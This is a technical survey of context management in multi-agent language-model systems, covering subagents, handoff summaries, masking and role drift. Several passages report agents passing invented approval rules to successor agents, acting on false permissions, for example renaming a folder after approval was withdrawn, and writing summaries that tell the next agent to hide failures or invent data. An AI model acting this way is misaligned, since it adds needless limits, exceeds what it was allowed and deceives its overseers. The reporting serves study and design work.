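Another experiment isolates the effect of an empty window. After a single agent had worked on a program for 8 to 12 hours, the researchers ran two kinds of session from the same code. One kept its long conversation and relied on compaction, while the other started a new, empty conversation every three hours. Across three tasks and two models, the fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly higher in only one. There, the old session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried many options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

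An empty context window can free a stuck agent, but a fresh session can provide one without a subagent. When Lyu and colleagues started a new group of agents from the same code, the score rose sooner than with the chain of fresh sessions, but at equal cost it ended about level or slightly lower.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) shows how much the division of labor matters. One of its tasks has an agent build servers that run AI models, and scores it on income per hour of GPU time. When the researchers allowed subagents, neither of the two agents tested started any. When they required at least five subagent tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from $7.31 to $10.32, but GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had kept all the GPU work for the main agent, and much of what its subagents wrote was never used in the server. The comparison appears to rest on very few runs.

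Subagents suit research tasks better than programming tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the three existing methods scored below the single agent on both programming tests. On the research test, two of the three scored 1 to 3 points above it, and the researchers' own method did slightly better still. They found more bridge edges in research and everyday tasks than in programming, where most steps depend on many earlier ones. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a related objection to parallel subagents, which is that agents that can't see each other's work make conflicting decisions. When Yuan and colleagues tested different limits, scores peaked at four agents and generally fell when subagents could start their own subagents.

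### Fresh and forked subagents

A fresh subagent may have to read the same files the lead has just read. Some toolkits avoid this with forked subagents, which inherit the lead's conversation. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) shows that Codex has this option, and Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, describe how LangChain built one for its Deep Agents toolkit. Deep Agents copies the conversation, removes the tool call that requested the subagent, and turns the call's task description into a user message with a fixed preamble that explains the new role.

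The word "fork" causes confusion. In *Mosaic*, it means a subagent with a fresh context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code's "context: fork" setting runs a skill (a package of instructions) in a subagent that also doesn't inherit the conversation.

Bengre and Curme recommend forks for agents that continue existing work. If the lead agent has traced an error to one function, a fork can write the fix without repeating the search. They recommend fresh subagents for reviewers, as Anthropic does. They also prefer fresh subagents for researchers working in parallel, since each fork would carry a copy of a history it doesn't need.

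They say that forks can be faster and cheaper, but they publish no measurements. A rough calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol prices suggests when a fork would be cheaper. Suppose the lead's conversation holds 60,000 tokens and the subagent will make eleven requests. Reading the history at the cached rate on every request would cost a fork about $0.26 in total. A fresh subagent that had to gather all 60,000 tokens would cost $0.48, because it reads them once at full price. If it needed only 20,000 of them, it would cost $0.16. The fork is therefore cheaper when the task requires more than about 33,000 tokens, or a little over half of the history. This ignores the time and output tokens that a fresh subagent spends finding the material, which favor the fork.

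A fork is not isolated from the lead's text. In the water case, a forked reviewer would read the lead's plans for the report and any remark that the leakage figure is settled. In-context imitation should also be strongest in a fork, because the reviewer's task comes after a long text in the lead's style. A developer who wants an independent reviewer therefore has to check which kind of subagent the software starts. For Claude Code, the handbook advises naming the reviewer with an @-mention, because a request in ordinary words leaves the model to decide whether to delegate.

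### Context folding

In context folding, one agent acts as both main agent and subagent in turn. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two tools, branch and return. Branch opens a side task with its own instructions, and the agent works on it with the main thread still in its context. Return ends the side task with a message about the outcome, and the software deletes the steps in between from the agent's context. Because the context goes back to its state before the branch, the provider can reuse its earlier computation. A branch is similar to a forked subagent, except that the main thread waits while it runs.

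The researchers tested folding with Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small open model, on 150 web research questions and 500 programming problems. The folding agent had a 32,000-token window and could open up to 10 branches. They compared it with agents that kept their full history and with one that summarized its history whenever the window filled. All the agents received further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeded.

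| Agent after training | Window | Research questions solved | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32,000 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries when the window is full | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The main thread ended at about 8,000 tokens, while the agent as a whole processed more than 100,000. But the folding agent solved only three more programming problems than the full-history agent with the large window. It also had more help in training, where it lost points for letting the main thread grow too long, straying from a branch's assignment and making failed tool calls. With the same plain training as the others, it solved 56.7 percent of the research questions and 56.4 percent of the programming problems, which was four more research questions than the large-window agent and slightly fewer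 programming problems.

Before this training, the folding agent trailed the large-window agent on both tests, so the model had to learn when to open a branch and what to bring back. Training without the penalties lengthened the main thread on research questions from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens, and only the penalties shortened it. With branches running in parallel, the agent read 110 web pages instead of 80 but did no better, solving 61.3 percent of the questions. Sun and colleagues suspect that these questions are best answered by following one trail in depth, and that parallel branches might help more with broader searches.

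### Subagents and loaded instructions

Developers often give an agent reusable skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. Normally, the agent loads the instructions into its own context window and follows them there. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared this with handing the package to a subagent, which reads the instructions in a new window and returns only its result. They used SkillsBench, a set of 87 long tasks that come with human-written skills.

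With those packages, loading the instructions worked as well as using subagents, or better, for every model tested. Most of the packages contained useful knowledge but did not specify the skill's input or output. The researchers then had AI tools write new packages from successful attempts at the tasks, which was possible for 64 of them. Each new description stated the skill's expected input and output. For example, one skill takes the path to a security scanner's report and a severity filter, and returns a list of records with eight named fields. With these packages, subagents did better than loaded instructions, and the smaller models gained the most.

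The comparison supports Anthropic's advice to state an objective and an output format, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that advice. The new packages also contained step-by-step procedures, and they came from successful runs on the same tasks the researchers used for testing. Either difference could have made a task easier to hand over.

For stronger models in the same experiment, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents lowered the peak context length, the longest context any one agent had to read, on more than 80 percent of tasks. Total token use rose substantially because the lead had to repeat information in each brief. For weaker models, the peak fell less and sometimes rose. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think those models gave up early when they loaded the instructions themselves, which kept their contexts short.

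When the researchers added descriptions of tools the task did not require, agents with subagents lost less accuracy than agents that loaded the instructions themselves. In a further test with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, they arranged the skills in a hierarchy, in which some skills only directed the agent to others. The best results came when the lead agent loaded the directing skills into its own window and gave subagents the skills that performed a defined procedure.

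## How a summary for the next agent is written

When the lead agent starts the reviewer, it can pass on the draft with a few lines about the work behind it. If the reviewer gets nothing else, it relies entirely on those lines to understand that work. Most experiments on such summaries study compaction rather than handoffs between agents, but the instructions for writing them can be much the same. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) includes a compaction prompt that asks for a summary "for another agent", although the same model will read it and continue the same task.

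### When the software asks for a summary

A summary is easiest to write at the end of a task. By then the researcher has found why the two leakage figures differ, so it can report both the discrepancy and the reason for it.

An agent whose context window is nearly full has to write its summary at a less convenient time. In the RECAP experiments, the software interrupts the agent when its context reaches 32,000 tokens, up to three times per task. If the interruption comes after the researcher has found both leakage figures but before it has found the explanation, the summary has to include the unresolved question, because picking one figure would end the search early.

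Software can also trigger a summary after a set number of turns. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) let 31 turns accumulate, then condensed the oldest 21 and left the latest ten unchanged. They point out that a fixed schedule ignores where one part of a task ends and the next begins. Sun and colleagues' context-folding agent avoids this problem by deciding itself when to end a branch.

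### Who writes the summary

The agent that did the work usually writes the summary, since it already has the record in its context window. The RECAP prompt follows the existing conversation, so a provider could also reuse its earlier computation. But the summary will repeat anything the agent misunderstood.

A separate summarizer lets the designer choose a different model and writing style. Lindenbauer and colleagues' software sent the older turns and any previous summary to a model with its own instructions. Providers could reuse little earlier computation for these calls, which made up as much as 7.2 percent of a task's cost.

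In some of the 36 scenarios in *Facts Without Rules* (2026), an agent summarizes the conversation it has read, and in others it forwards the transcript to a summarizer. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of how rules weaken in handoffs, uses a separate writer. A reviewer with the full record identifies what is blocking a request, the writer produces the handoff, and an executor chooses an action. The executor does not see the full policy, so it cannot look up the original rule if the writer softens it.

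The receiver could also build its own account by asking questions. Codex allows a version of this, since its lead agent can send more work to a subagent that has already reported. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a related design for coding agents, in which the receiver queries the record instead of the other agent. A new agent starts with short files on the current state, decisions and tasks, and opens parts of the conversation log when it needs them. In both designs, the receiver has to know what to look for. The reviewer might ask where the 27 percent comes from, but nothing in the draft would prompt it to ask about nitrate.

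### What goes in and what stays word for word

The RECAP prompt calls for a concise, structured summary of current progress and key decisions, important constraints and observations, clear next steps, and any data or references the next agent needs. It forbids tool calls during that turn. The software then builds the new context as *h̃ₜ = (I, mₜ, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)*, where *I* is the original system prompt and task, *mₜ* is the summary, *aₜ₋₁* is the agent's latest action and *oₜ₋₁* is its result. A sentence before the summary explains that another agent began the work and that the next agent should build on it instead of repeating it. The software deletes everything else, including any earlier summary.

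Keeping the task prompt word for word prevents a careless summary from changing the goal. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) instead gave the next agent only the system prompt and the summary, so it saw the user's request only as the previous agent had paraphrased it. Chu notes that this may give the summary more influence than it has in commercial products.

An agent that has the latest step can continue from the exact error message or page it was working on. A reviewer taking over from a researcher has little use for the researcher's last search, so the text to keep for the reviewer is the user's request and the draft.

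The RECAP prompt calls for decisions but not the reasons behind them. *ESAA-Conversational* stores each decision with its rationale and sources. If a summary includes only the fact that the report uses 27 percent, the reviewer can't tell whether a newer figure from the company should replace it. Adding that the company leaves out customers' pipes lets the reviewer check whether the new figure does the same.

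The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a handoff file that gives the goal in the original brief's terms, the open issues with the drawbacks of each option, and all constraints in full. It explains that a constraint recorded only in the old transcript is lost in the handoff. To test the file, the developer starts a clean session with only that file and checks whether the agent can name the finished work, the open issues and the next check.

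Software can fill in part of the summary without a model. In an example from *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, one part of the handoff lists recorded facts, such as the changed files and the latest test result. A separate part contains the previous agent's notes on the problem and what remains uncertain. In the water case, software could also list every page the researcher opened, including the one with the nitrate reading, even if the researcher didn't mention it.

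### Two handoffs for the water report

Suppose the lead agent asks the researcher and the drafter for a short account to give to the reviewer. A poor one might read:

> The research went really well! We worked through about thirty documents and now have a good understanding of the city's water supply. Leakage was tricky because the sources disagreed, but we resolved it and the draft uses the right figure. Water quality looks fine overall, with nothing major to report. The draft reads nicely and is nearly ready to publish, so please give it a final polish and keep the friendly tone.

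The reviewer learns that the sources disagreed, but not which sources, by how much or why. It has only the writer's assurance that the leakage figure is right. The line about water quality leaves out the nitrate reading, and the closing request limits the reviewer to copy editing. To review the work properly, it would have to repeat the research.

A better handoff has about the same length:

> Your goal is to find errors and unsupported claims in the draft report on the city's water supply. We decided to use the regulator's leakage figure of 27 percent because the company's figure of 18 percent leaves out leaks on customers' pipes. One well showed a high nitrate reading, which the draft does not mention. The researcher found no second source for it and stopped looking. Comment on the draft, but do not rewrite it. First check the leakage figure in the regulator's report, then judge whether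 nitrate belongs in the draft. The files are water-draft and water-notes.

With this handoff, the reviewer can open the regulator's report, confirm the figure and see whether the draft explains what it counts. It can search again for the nitrate reading or ask the drafter to mention it with a warning. But the handoff still steers the reviewer toward the points the other agents considered doubtful. If the researcher had misread the population figure without noticing, nothing in the handoff would point the reviewer to the error.

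### Summarizing compared with blanking old tool outputs

A summary takes an extra model call and can introduce mistakes, so a designer might prefer to delete old material. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Tool outputs made up about 84 percent of the text in an average turn. One version of the agent kept its full history. A second kept its reasoning and tool calls but replaced every output older than the latest ten turns with a short placeholder, a method called observation masking. A third used the summaries described above. Each attempt could run up to 250 turns. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost of an attempt.

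| Model | Full history | Old outputs blanked | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

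Blanking matched or nearly matched summaries in four of the five setups and beat them by 5 points in the fifth. It also cost less in four of the five. In the fifth setup, agents using either method solved significantly fewer problems than agents given the full history.

Summaries also made some agents work longer. Qwen3-Coder took 15 percent more turns with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Similarly, a reviewer that reads only "we got to the bottom of it" can't see signs that the work failed.

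The researchers also combined the methods, blanking old outputs first and summarizing only after many more turns. On 50 problems, this cost 7 percent less than blanking alone and 11 percent less than summarizing alone.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, dispute the savings. They ran blanking and summarizing on 201 SWE-bench Verified problems with three newer open models and calculated the cost of each run as *U + cC + pO*. *U*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and *c* and *p* are the prices of cached input and output relative to uncached input. The table shows how each method changed the cost compared with keeping everything, first with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal input price, as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and then with no discount.

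| Model | Blanking, *c* = 0.1 | Blanking, no discount | Summaries, *c* = 0.1 | Summaries, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | +116% | −19% | +22% | −14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +87% | −25% | +28% | +3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +76% | −24% | −19% | −53% |

Blanking does worse because it changes the history on every turn once the agent has made more than ten tool calls, and everything after the first change loses the cache discount. If cached tokens cost a fraction *c* of the full price, deleting *B* tokens saves *cB* on each of the *R* remaining requests, but re-reading the *S* tokens after the deletion costs an extra *(1 − c)S*. Deletion therefore saves money only if *R·c·B > (1 − c)·S*. With 1,000 deleted tokens, 5,000 tokens after them and cached tokens at a tenth of the full price, deletion saves money only after more than 45 further requests.

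Waiting until twenty old outputs had accumulated and then blanking ten at once reduced the extra cost for Qwen3.6-27B to 5 percent above that of keeping its full history. But agents also reacted to missing text by fetching it again or working longer. Yang and colleagues tested 33 combinations of method, model and agent software, and none was consistently cheaper than keeping everything across the range of current prices.

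Their results on quality are closer to those from 2025. Neither blanking nor summarizing detectably changed the share of problems that Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3-Coder solved. Summaries were cheapest with Qwen3.8-27B, but they lowered its share by 7.8 points. The quality figures are rough because each model attempted each problem only once per method and ran without extended reasoning.

Software engineering agents read long files and test logs, which may make blanking work better for them. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested web research agents, whose work is closer to the water researcher's. They kept the latest five rounds of results and let agents reopen older pages. Blanking raised accuracy from 62.9 to 74.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B with a good search engine. It made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy for stronger agents that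 could ignore irrelevant text, and on another test it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 4.8 points. Agents usually made many more tool calls after blanking. The study did not test summaries.

In all of these experiments, one agent continued its own work, but a reviewer would need something different. Blanking the researcher's tool outputs would remove the regulator's report and the nitrate page while keeping all the researcher's commentary, so the reviewer would see almost only the researcher's own words.

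### Training an agent to use summaries

Jiang and colleagues tried to improve summaries through training. Their principle is that an agent should act after compaction as it would have acted with its full history. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each token the agent writes after the summary, they compare the model's predictions in two situations:

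*D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃, s) ‖ π(· | h, s) )*

Here *π* is the model's distribution over the next token, *h̃* is the shortened context, *h* is the full history and *s* is the text written since compaction. The total *D* is the behavior distortion. RECAP lowers the reward for a summary when *D* is large and trains the model to act afterward more like it would have with the full history. It adds both signals to the usual reward for solving the task, weighting the new part by *λ*.

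The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, separately on 300 web research questions and 300 programming problems. They tested it on 150 other questions and on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version of the model | Window | Research questions solved | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full history | 128,000 | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Untrained, summaries | 32,000 | 40.7% | 45.8% |
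| Trained on task reward, summaries | 32,000 | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP, summaries | 32,000 | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Trained on task reward, full history | 128,000 | 63.8% | 55.5% |

RECAP did nearly as well as keeping the full history on research questions but not on programming. Its advantage over ordinary training with summaries is smaller than it looks. On the research test, its 4.6-point lead is about seven questions, and its four evaluation runs had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. On programming, the gain depended on the weight *λ*. The value Jiang and colleagues chose using separate problems gave 51.1 percent, but two of the other three they tried gave 46.3 and 46.5 percent, slightly below ordinary training.

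They also tested the two new signals separately. Rewarding only the summary lowered the research score to 56.7 percent and made summaries 56 percent longer. Training only the actions after the summary raised the score to 60.3 percent, with summaries less than half the usual length. In this experiment, teaching the model to work from a summary helped more than teaching it to write one, but doing both worked best.

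The method suits an agent that continues its own task. Its target would be wrong for the reviewer, because a designer does not want the reviewer to act as the researcher or drafter would have with the full transcript.

### The partner's words in the summary

When a researcher agent summarizes its own work, it decides what matters, how confident to sound and which words to use. The summary is shorter than the transcript, but the reviewer agent may still imitate the researcher's writing or accept its assumptions.

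Chu measured how often an agent's assumptions enter a summary as rules. Small open models did fictional office and coding tasks, while a hidden ledger recorded which actions needed approval. In a set of 2,138 summaries, two Claude agents confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4 percent of gpt-oss-20b's. False permissions appeared in 0.1 and 1.3 percent, respectively. These rates are rough because the Claude agents read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, and human readers agreed with them only moderately.

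Many of the invented restrictions began as guesses. On one set of tasks, 46 of 64 appeared after the agent had wondered in its reasoning whether an action needed approval. Chu changed a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," to state that any such requirement comes from the rules and the user's request. On tasks Chu had not used to develop the fix, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent.

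False permissions were rarer but could lead to unauthorized actions. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler. Across two sets of replays, the filler cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu decided to combine those sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

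OpenAI has found similar problems in training, according to Chu. In one case, an agent followed restrictions its predecessor had made up. OpenAI also flagged summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data, at rates of 2.15 percent for one model and 0.27 percent for another.

A designer can make a handoff more neutral by having a third agent write it, with its own style instructions, such as to use plain statements without praise. But that agent has to read the partner's transcript, so it may also imitate it, and it may repeat the partner's guesses as facts. For example, if it reads "leakage settled", it has little reason to reopen the question.

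Fixed fields leave less room for the partner's style. One format in *Facts Without Rules* separates the facts needed for the work from their local context. A field for open questions also makes an omission easier to notice, because an empty field stands out more than a missing sentence. But the partner still chooses what to enter, and can write "Water quality: fine" in a field as easily as in a paragraph.

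When a summary gives sources for its facts, the reviewer can check them. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) includes a prompt for a lead agent, the only agent that sees the user's full request. The prompt requires the lead to write one entry for each mandatory requirement and copy the supporting words exactly from the request. In the water case, the researcher could attach the regulator's sentence defining leakage, so that the reviewer reads the regulator's words as well as the researcher's.

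Chu's experiments suggest that correct facts work best when they replace the partner's claim rather than appear alongside it. When Chu planted a false approval in the summaries, the next agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end lowered that to 42, while replacing the false sentence with filler lowered it to 1. Deleting a claim was not always enough. When Chu tested invented restrictions on new tasks, replacing the sentence with filler only reduced the number of runs with needless requests for approval from 126 to 119 of 148. Rewriting the sentence with the correct permission reduced it to 43.

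## Whether hiding or shortening a partner's text reduces role bleed

To reduce echoing, which tended to begin late in a conversation, Shekkizhar and colleagues suggested that software could summarize the conversation or restate each agent's identity about every three turns. They tried the restatement but not the summary, which would have shortened the history. The software added the reminder to the end of the agent's own latest message, under a heading about reasserting its identity. One customer agent, which already sounded like hotel staff, continued the pattern by ending its next message with the same heading and reminder, where the hotel agent could read them.

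No published study appears to have changed how much of a partner's text an agent reads, kept everything else the same, and counted how often the agent leaves its role. Luo and Laban counted role reversals but removed no text. Experiments on chats between people and AI removed or summarized text but scored the quality of the answers. *ContextEcho* covers summaries in long coding sessions, but it measures register (how a model writes) rather than role.

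### Relabeling the partner's text

Egocentric projection changes only the speaker labels in a conversation. After *t* messages, the software holds the record *Hₜ = ((s₁, c₁), …, (sₜ, cₜ))*, in which *sₖ* is the speaker of message *k* and *cₖ* is its wording. Before agent *i* writes, the software computes that agent's view of the record:

*Ψᵢ(Hₜ) = ((φᵢ(s₁), c₁), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ))*

The function *φᵢ* replaces a speaker's name with "self" if agent *i* is the speaker and with "partner" otherwise. If a client writes that investing is confusing, the client later sees that sentence labeled "self" and the adviser sees it labeled "partner". With more than two agents, each partner can have a separate label, so the water reviewer could see which paragraphs came from the researcher and which from the drafter. Luo and Laban describe this extension but tested only pairs.

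The experiment compared the method with an ordinary conversation history, using 50 invented clients who each had three conversations of at most 20 messages. A client brought a problem such as financial planning to a second agent, whose prompt told it to react as a peer and not to give structured advice. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus played both parts, in all nine pairings. Another model, Qwen-max, judged whether any message adopted the partner's role. Two human annotators answered the same question without seeing its verdicts.

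| Client | Partner | Ordinary history, people | Ordinary history, AI judge | Relabeled, people | Relabeled, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 76% | 0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 63% | 64% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen | 57% | 52% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 4% | 0% | 7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 41% | 32% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | Qwen | 24% | 20% | 0% | 9.2% |
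| Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen | DeepSeek | 33% | 22% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 19% | 16% | 0% | 7.2% |

The annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with the ordinary history and in none after relabeling, which fits the explanation that ambiguous role labels cause echoing.

The AI judge did not confirm the zeros, flagging 3 to 24 percent of the relabeled conversations. With a DeepSeek client and a GPT-4o-mini partner, it flagged more after relabeling than before. Most of these flags were probably false alarms. On conversations with the ordinary history, the judge agreed with the annotators 86 percent of the time, about 97 percent of its flags were right, and it caught about 86 percent of the cases they had found. These figures imply that the annotators found echoing in roughly 86 percent of that sample and that the judge flagged about 15 percent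 of the few conversations they considered clean. A similar false-alarm rate could account for the flags after relabeling, which average 11 percent.

The human checking was also uneven. According to the main text, the annotators read every relabeled conversation but only 50 random ones per pairing with the ordinary history. According to a table caption, however, they checked conversations that the judge had flagged. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary history, where they found more echoing than the judge in eight of nine pairings. If the caption is accurate for the relabeled conversations, the annotators never saw any echoes there that the judge missed. Even if they read all of those conversations, finding no echoing in 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. Echoing could also appear after the twentieth message.

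The improvement from relabeling depends on how bad the ordinary history was. Luo and Laban describe that history as a standard dialogue with role labels and, in an appendix, as a shared transcript in a chat format with fixed roles, but they do not print the format. Most likely, both agents got the same labels, a mistake that Google's ADK toolkit already avoids by rewriting the history. The experiment therefore probably shows the damage that wrong labels do. It did not include a version with correct "user" and "assistant" labels, so it cannot show whether "self" and "partner" work any better.

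Relabeling stabilized the client's personality less than its role. Luo and Laban asked each client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, before the conversation and at intervals during it. They converted the answers to vectors and measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the early and late answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Relabeling lowered cumulative drift by 0.006 to 0.042 for the three pairings of a model with itself, though the change in motivation was not reliable for DeepSeek. A client can evidently keep its role while its personality shifts, so the trained habit of acting as an assistant may still have an effect.

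### Why private histories did not protect the Salesforce agents

Customer agents in the echoing study echoed even though each had a private history with its own messages correctly labeled, perhaps because the labels "user" and "assistant" also imply who serves whom. Shekkizhar and colleagues print reasoning that gives this idea some support. After a hotel confirmed a booking, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway" and planned to end the conversation politely. Its next message would go to the hotel, so the model was apparently treating the hotel as a user to look after. In another conversation, a customer agent told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you," although its tool for storing offers was meant to help it choose a room for the traveler.

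The researchers see a strong cooperative tendency in this kind of reasoning and do not discuss labels. The two causes may work together, since labeling the other side as a user could trigger the trained habit of serving users.

The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to labels. A booking ends with one side giving a confirmation and the other receiving it, while a chat about household budgeting has no such exchange. Luo and Laban's second agent had to sound like a peer, so its messages contained little sales or service language for the client to copy. The studies had no model in common. Running the hotel negotiations once with "user" and "assistant" and once with "self" and "partner" would show whether the labels matter there.

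The only partner text left to hide in the Salesforce setup was the messages. Software could remove or shorten the older ones, but an agent has to read the latest one to answer it.

### Removing or summarizing earlier turns

If role bleed comes mostly from the latest message, trimming older ones will not help much. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) cites a study by Lu and colleagues in which identity drift depended largely on the current input and did not accumulate over the conversation. The rise in echoing during the Salesforce conversations suggests that drift can accumulate, although the rise coincided with the closing of the deal.

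Some evidence that shortening weakens imitation comes from chats between a person and a single model. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the next message with different amounts of history. In one version, they replaced each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary and kept the user's messages in full. GPT-5 often judged the answers written from summaries to be as good as or better than those written from the full history, and their median length was about 25 percent shorter. With full replies in view, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of addressing the new question.

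The researchers call the problem context pollution: errors, fabrications and stylistic habits in earlier replies carry over into later ones. In one of their examples, a user got code for UMAP, a way of mapping data, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the earlier code was in its context, the model kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug. It wrote a correct program when that code was left out.

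Here the model was imitating its own text and had the same role throughout, so the experiment could not detect role bleed. A reviewer might likewise copy less from a summary of the drafter's work than from the transcript, or it might copy little from either if the software clearly marks the text as the drafter's.

A summary's usefulness may also depend on what its writer has read. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user reveals a question piece by piece. Models tend to guess the missing pieces and then stick with their guesses. The paper proposes that a separate model first work out from the user's messages alone what the user wants. That model then checks the assistant's earlier work against the request, and the software rebuilds the conversation from the result. On programming questions chosen for their difficulty,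 this raised the share of correct answers from 15.8 to 64.4 percent.

When the researchers also let the analyzer read the assistant's messages while working out the request, accuracy fell below that of the unmodified conversation on two of three tasks. Telling the analyzer to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. A faithful summary of the whole history did not reproduce the gain either, even with more computation.

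These experiments measured only whether answers were correct, and the researchers regenerated only the final turn of each conversation. Still, the results suggest that keeping a mistaken line of thought from the summarizer can matter more than shortening the text. In the water case, a brief based only on the user's request would keep the drafter's assumptions from the reviewer, but it would also omit whatever only the drafter and the researcher knew.

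An agent may also drift with no partner to imitate. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic, a goal or assigned roles. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Thirteen kinds of intervention, including changing the agents' memory and mixing models from different families, did not reliably widen the range of meanings. A single model that read only its own output showed the same early slowdown.

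That result weakens the feedback explanation only if agents narrow their subject matter and lose their roles for the same reason, which the experiment did not examine. It suggests that a subagent with a long transcript of its own can become repetitive even in complete isolation.

A designer can also try to hold an agent in its role by adding text. Leins and colleagues added reminders to conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD, without removing any text. A fixed two-sentence reminder of the persona cut the rate of drift by 22 to 27 percent, less than repeating the whole description did. The largest reduction, 87 percent, came from a separate model that compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote a specific correction. This correction drew on the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so part of the gain may come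 from coaching the student on the measured items. Each reminder was a temporary message that disappeared after the student's next reply. The Salesforce reminder became part of the agent's own previous message, which may be why it disrupted the conversation.

Leins and colleagues also cite experiments by Robinette and colleagues that tested several ways, including summarization, to keep a model following instructions in a long context. Compliance improved by up to 79 percent, but Leins and colleagues give no separate figure for summaries.

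### Register before and after compaction

Compaction offers a natural test of shortening because the same agent continues the same task afterward. *ContextEcho* uses 57 sessions that volunteers recorded in Claude Code and Codex, containing 169 compactions. The researchers copied an agent's context at a chosen point, asked the copy a question unrelated to its work and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session.

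One such question was about the model's favorite programming language. In a new chat, a model may reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may choose Python and explain why. A Claude model rated each answer from 0, fully drifted, to 3, fully in the usual assistant register. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. They define the drift gap as

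*Δ = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)*

A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its usual register. In the main analysis, which used Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165. The average change from just before a compaction to just after it was −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as too small to count as an effect.

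The margin of 0.08 is about half of the average gap, so a summary could remove a good part of the drift and still count as having no effect. The result makes a full reset unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a modest improvement.

Replacing the session's history with a different real session, or with shuffled pieces of real sessions, also shifted register about as much as the original did. The cause therefore seems to be the general character of long working sessions rather than anything specific a particular user or model wrote. A summary of a coding session is still coding-session material, which may explain why summarizing had so little effect. If role bleed worked the same way, a summary of the drafter's work would not protect the reviewer much unless it also changed the kind of text the reviewer reads.

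A comparison of 23 models comes closer to a handoff between agents. Every model continued a session that a Claude model had produced, although other companies made most of the 23. Seventeen shifted by at least 0.30 points. Another agent's transcript can therefore change a model's register when it is presented as the model's own earlier output, but none of these models had a role of its own, so the comparison did not test whether a model would lose its role.

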